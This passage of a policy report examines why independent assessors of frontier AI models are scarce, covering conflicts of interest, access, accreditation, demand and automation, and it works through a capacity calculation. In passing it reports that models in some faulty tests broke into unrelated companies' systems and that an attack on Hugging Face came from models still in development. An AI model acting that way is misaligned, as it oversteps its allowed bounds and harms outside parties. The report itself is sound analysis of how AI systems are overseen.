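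This conflicts with the rules on independence. AI companies told Curi that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models, and an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. A cooling-off period would temporarily bar such a person from assessing Anthropic, and limits on shareholdings could exclude others for longer. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. The field is so small that a rule covering spouses and former colleagues as well as shares would exclude many of its most experienced members.

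Some White House officials and AI executives already consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models instead. That would immediately supply many skilled assessors, but they would have a different conflict of interest, since a harsh report would hurt a competitor. Developers would also be reluctant to let rivals see how their models work.

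### Access as a cause of scarcity

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual tests shortly before release come too late, because a model can cause serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the Hugging Face attack did come from models that OpenAI was still developing.

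Limited access also slows the training of new assessors. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on publicly available information and products. An assessor who has only used a finished chatbot gets no practice in reading training records or finding gaps in a developer's monitoring. Assessors who do get access gain experience and are more likely to be chosen again, so new ones have trouble getting started.

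### Late standards and slow accreditation

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, but ISO (2025) did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for the bodies that certify against it, until July 2025. For those 19 months, accreditation bodies had to judge AI certifiers without a standard written for them. UKAS granted its first accreditation of an AI certifier, to BSI, on November 17, 2025, four months after ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. ANAB started its programme in January 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the lack of a standard may have delayed accreditation but did not prevent it.

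Applications to ANAB can take a long time. According to its list, ControlCase, an American firm, applied for the AI standard in March 2025 and was still waiting 18 months later. But the firm's application for a long-established business continuity standard had been pending even longer, since October 2024, so the delay may have had little to do with the novelty of AI. Only four applicants were on the list in September 2026, compared with 15 certifiers that had applied early in ANAB's programme.

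Accreditation bodies need AI specialists too. UKAS hired some under contract for its pilot, and invited more to contribute. It also had to send staff to watch certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. To move much faster, accreditation bodies would have to recruit some of the same people that assessors need.

There are still few agreed methods for testing frontier models, which leaves little to accredit. In 2023, Chinese researchers found that their country's many testing standards often gave different results, according to Semafor. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods used to evaluate them.

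### Uncertain demand and legal risk

An assessor has to pay new staff while they learn, so it needs some confidence that there will be work for them. For years, assessors had little such confidence. In 2023, Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs the audit firm Eticas, told Semafor that her biggest battle was persuading industry leaders that they needed audits at all.

By late 2026, political support was much stronger, and nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But the statement does not provide money to hire assessors. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and Irwin considers the federal FRONTIER Act unlikely to pass in this Congress. In Massachusetts, lawmakers were still negotiating a bill in November that would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every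 four months. A firm that hired 20 evaluators to prepare for the bill could be left without enough work if the final text dropped those evaluations, as New York's lawmakers dropped the audit from the RAISE Act. Assessors have already seen the EU postpone a date set in law.

Legal risk may also keep some firms out of the field. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect assessors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but they give no figure for how many firms stay away for fear of being sued. The fear is reasonable, because models in Irregular's faulty tests broke into the systems of unrelated companies. The proposed protection is conditional because overly broad protection would leave such companies with nobody to sue.

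### A worked example of capacity

Two formulas show how quickly frequent testing can use up a small workforce:

assessor-days needed = systems × tests per year × days per test

assessor-days available = assessors × working days per year

Mowshowitz describes a team of six from Apollo at OpenAI for four months, which would come to about 480 assessor-days if everyone worked full time. The example below assumes that each test takes much less work, 120 assessor-days, or six people for four working weeks. It also assumes 20 systems to test and 40 qualified assessors, each available for testing 200 days a year. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real market.

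The 40 assessors can supply 8,000 days a year. Yearly tests need 20 × 1 × 120 = 2,400 days, while quarterly tests need four times as many. The last column shows what happens if conflicts of interest rule out ten assessors, leaving 6,000 days.

| How often each system is tested | Days needed | Share of capacity with 40 assessors | Share of capacity with 30 assessors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every year | 2,400 | 30% | 40% |
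| Every four months | 7,200 | 90% | 120% |
| Every three months | 9,600 | 120% | 160% |
| Every three months, partly automated | 6,400 | 80% | 107% |

The automated case assumes that software does 50 of the 120 days of work, mostly running and grading the tests, and that people need ten days to check its results. Each test therefore takes 80 days of human work. Quarterly testing is then possible with 40 assessors, but not with 30.

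Barring people only from assessing companies they have ties to reduces assessment capacity much less than barring them from the whole field. Suppose the ten people may not assess a company that makes eight of the 20 systems, but may assess anyone else. With automation, assessing that company's systems takes 8 × 4 × 80 = 2,560 days of work. The other 30 assessors can supply this, and enough people are left for the remaining 12 systems.

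A workforce can also have enough time on average but too little of one skill. If each test includes 15 days of work by a biological weapons specialist, and only four of the 40 assessors qualify, they can supply 800 days of that work. Testing every four months would take 900, so the schedule would fail even though the workforce as a whole had time to spare.

Assessors can also be in short supply when several developers release models at once. In an average month, 40 assessors can together work about 670 days, enough for five complete tests. If seven developers wanted to release models that month, at least two would have to wait or release without a completed test, even if the law required only one test a year.

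### Britain's roadmap and personal credentials

The British government published its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* on September 3, 2025. UKAS summarises the roadmap's main commitments as making AI assurance a profession, strengthening skills frameworks, improving information sharing and launching an AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Better access to information could produce competent assessors by letting more people practise. The fund could too, if it paid for training or new test methods. A skills framework mainly describes what people should learn, so it helps only if someone teaches it.

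UKAS aligned its accreditation programme with the roadmap. It has since finished its pilot for AI management systems and passed new applications to its regular operations team, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. Accreditation gives buyers a way to avoid unchecked certifiers. But most firms that qualify already certify other things, and accreditation does not by itself increase the number of auditors they employ.

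Individuals can now get credentials as well. In 2023, the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors announced plans for a code of conduct, a training curriculum and eventually a certification programme. On August 18, 2026, PECB (2026) became the first organisation that UKAS had accredited to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems. TRECCERT claims to be the first that ANAB accredited to do this. UKAS and ANAB checked the organisations that award the credentials, not each person who holds one.

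A course that teaches a security auditor how AI risk assessments work may add a competent auditor, but certifying someone who already does the job doesn't increase the number of assessors. Employers seem to treat credentials as a useful start. In the recruiter's search, certifications in AI governance and privacy counted in candidates' favour, but the client still trained its consultants thoroughly before they worked on real cases. Neither the PECB nor the TRECCERT credential is designed to show that someone can test a frontier model.

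### Tiers, consortia and automation

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting frontier auditors in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialties. This could make better use of people who are already competent at part of the job, though it would not train anyone. In the worked example, if ordinary auditors took over 40 of the 120 days by checking records, quarterly testing would need 6,400 specialist days, the same as with automation. However, a developer could advertise an audit by a lower-tier firm as if it covered everything.

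A security firm with no expertise in biology could form a consortium with a university laboratory and take on work that neither could do alone. But if three consortia all name the same four biologists, a government that adds up the biologists in each consortium will count twelve when there are only four.

Automation can add capacity without adding people or certificates. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* reports that the accounting firm recently set 100 AI agents to review a major company's financial statements alongside its human auditors. KPMG's head of audit in Britain said the agents sometimes asked better questions than the people did. But staff had to instruct the agents, supply data from earlier audits, check the work and sign off on the results, and a human accountant stepped in when an agent got a regulatory point wrong. KPMG has reason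 to be optimistic, since it plans to try the method at 20 more companies and hopes to sell it, but it said the technology could not yet handle thousands of audits.

Financial auditors also have detailed standards to check an agent's answer against. Frontier evaluators often lack such standards, so they may have to spend more time reviewing automated results. If they used a developer's model to judge that same developer, a fault in the model could affect both the system under test and the assessor's tool.

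Another way to bridge the gap is for the government to carry out some assessments until enough IVOs exist. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were writing a bill to do this. It would add assessors only if the government attracted people who would not otherwise work for an IVO. Stein and colleagues describe public bodies as less flexible with their resources than private auditors, but able to build up expertise when the public cares enough about a risk.

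### Whether supply is really the limit

Some evidence suggests that there are enough assessors to meet demand. In New York, employers ordered few audits and auditors did not complain of overwork, so the limit there was demand. For ISO/IEC 42001, the number of accredited certifiers is growing and few applicants are waiting at ANAB. A company that wants this certificate can probably find someone to issue it, though the choice may be narrower in some countries or industries.

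Until the autumn of 2026, lack of access probably limited the assessment of frontier models more than the shortage of qualified assessors did. Training another 50 people would have achieved little if none of them could see the records they needed. Money had become less of an obstacle, at least for METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Since then, two developers have opened up somewhat to outside assessors, and the size of the workforce has begun to matter more. METR has six people at Anthropic, over a tenth of its full-time staff, and has also agreed to work at OpenAI. If Google, Meta and xAI all asked for teams of the same size, METR would need another 18 people. A law like the one proposed in Massachusetts would increase the strain by requiring evaluators to return every few months, whether or not they had found anything interesting.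 Nat Purser of AVERI, the non-profit that promotes frontier audits, told Irwin that continuing audits were "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable challenge.

Lawmakers could start by giving a few qualified evaluators a legal right to the information they need and requiring one thorough assessment a year, then require more frequent assessments as the workforce grows. Starting with quarterly tests would create demand sooner, but until enough people had the skills, developers would either have to wait or get quicker, shallower tests. If the law also set the schedule for these increases in advance, assessors could start training people before the extra work arrived.
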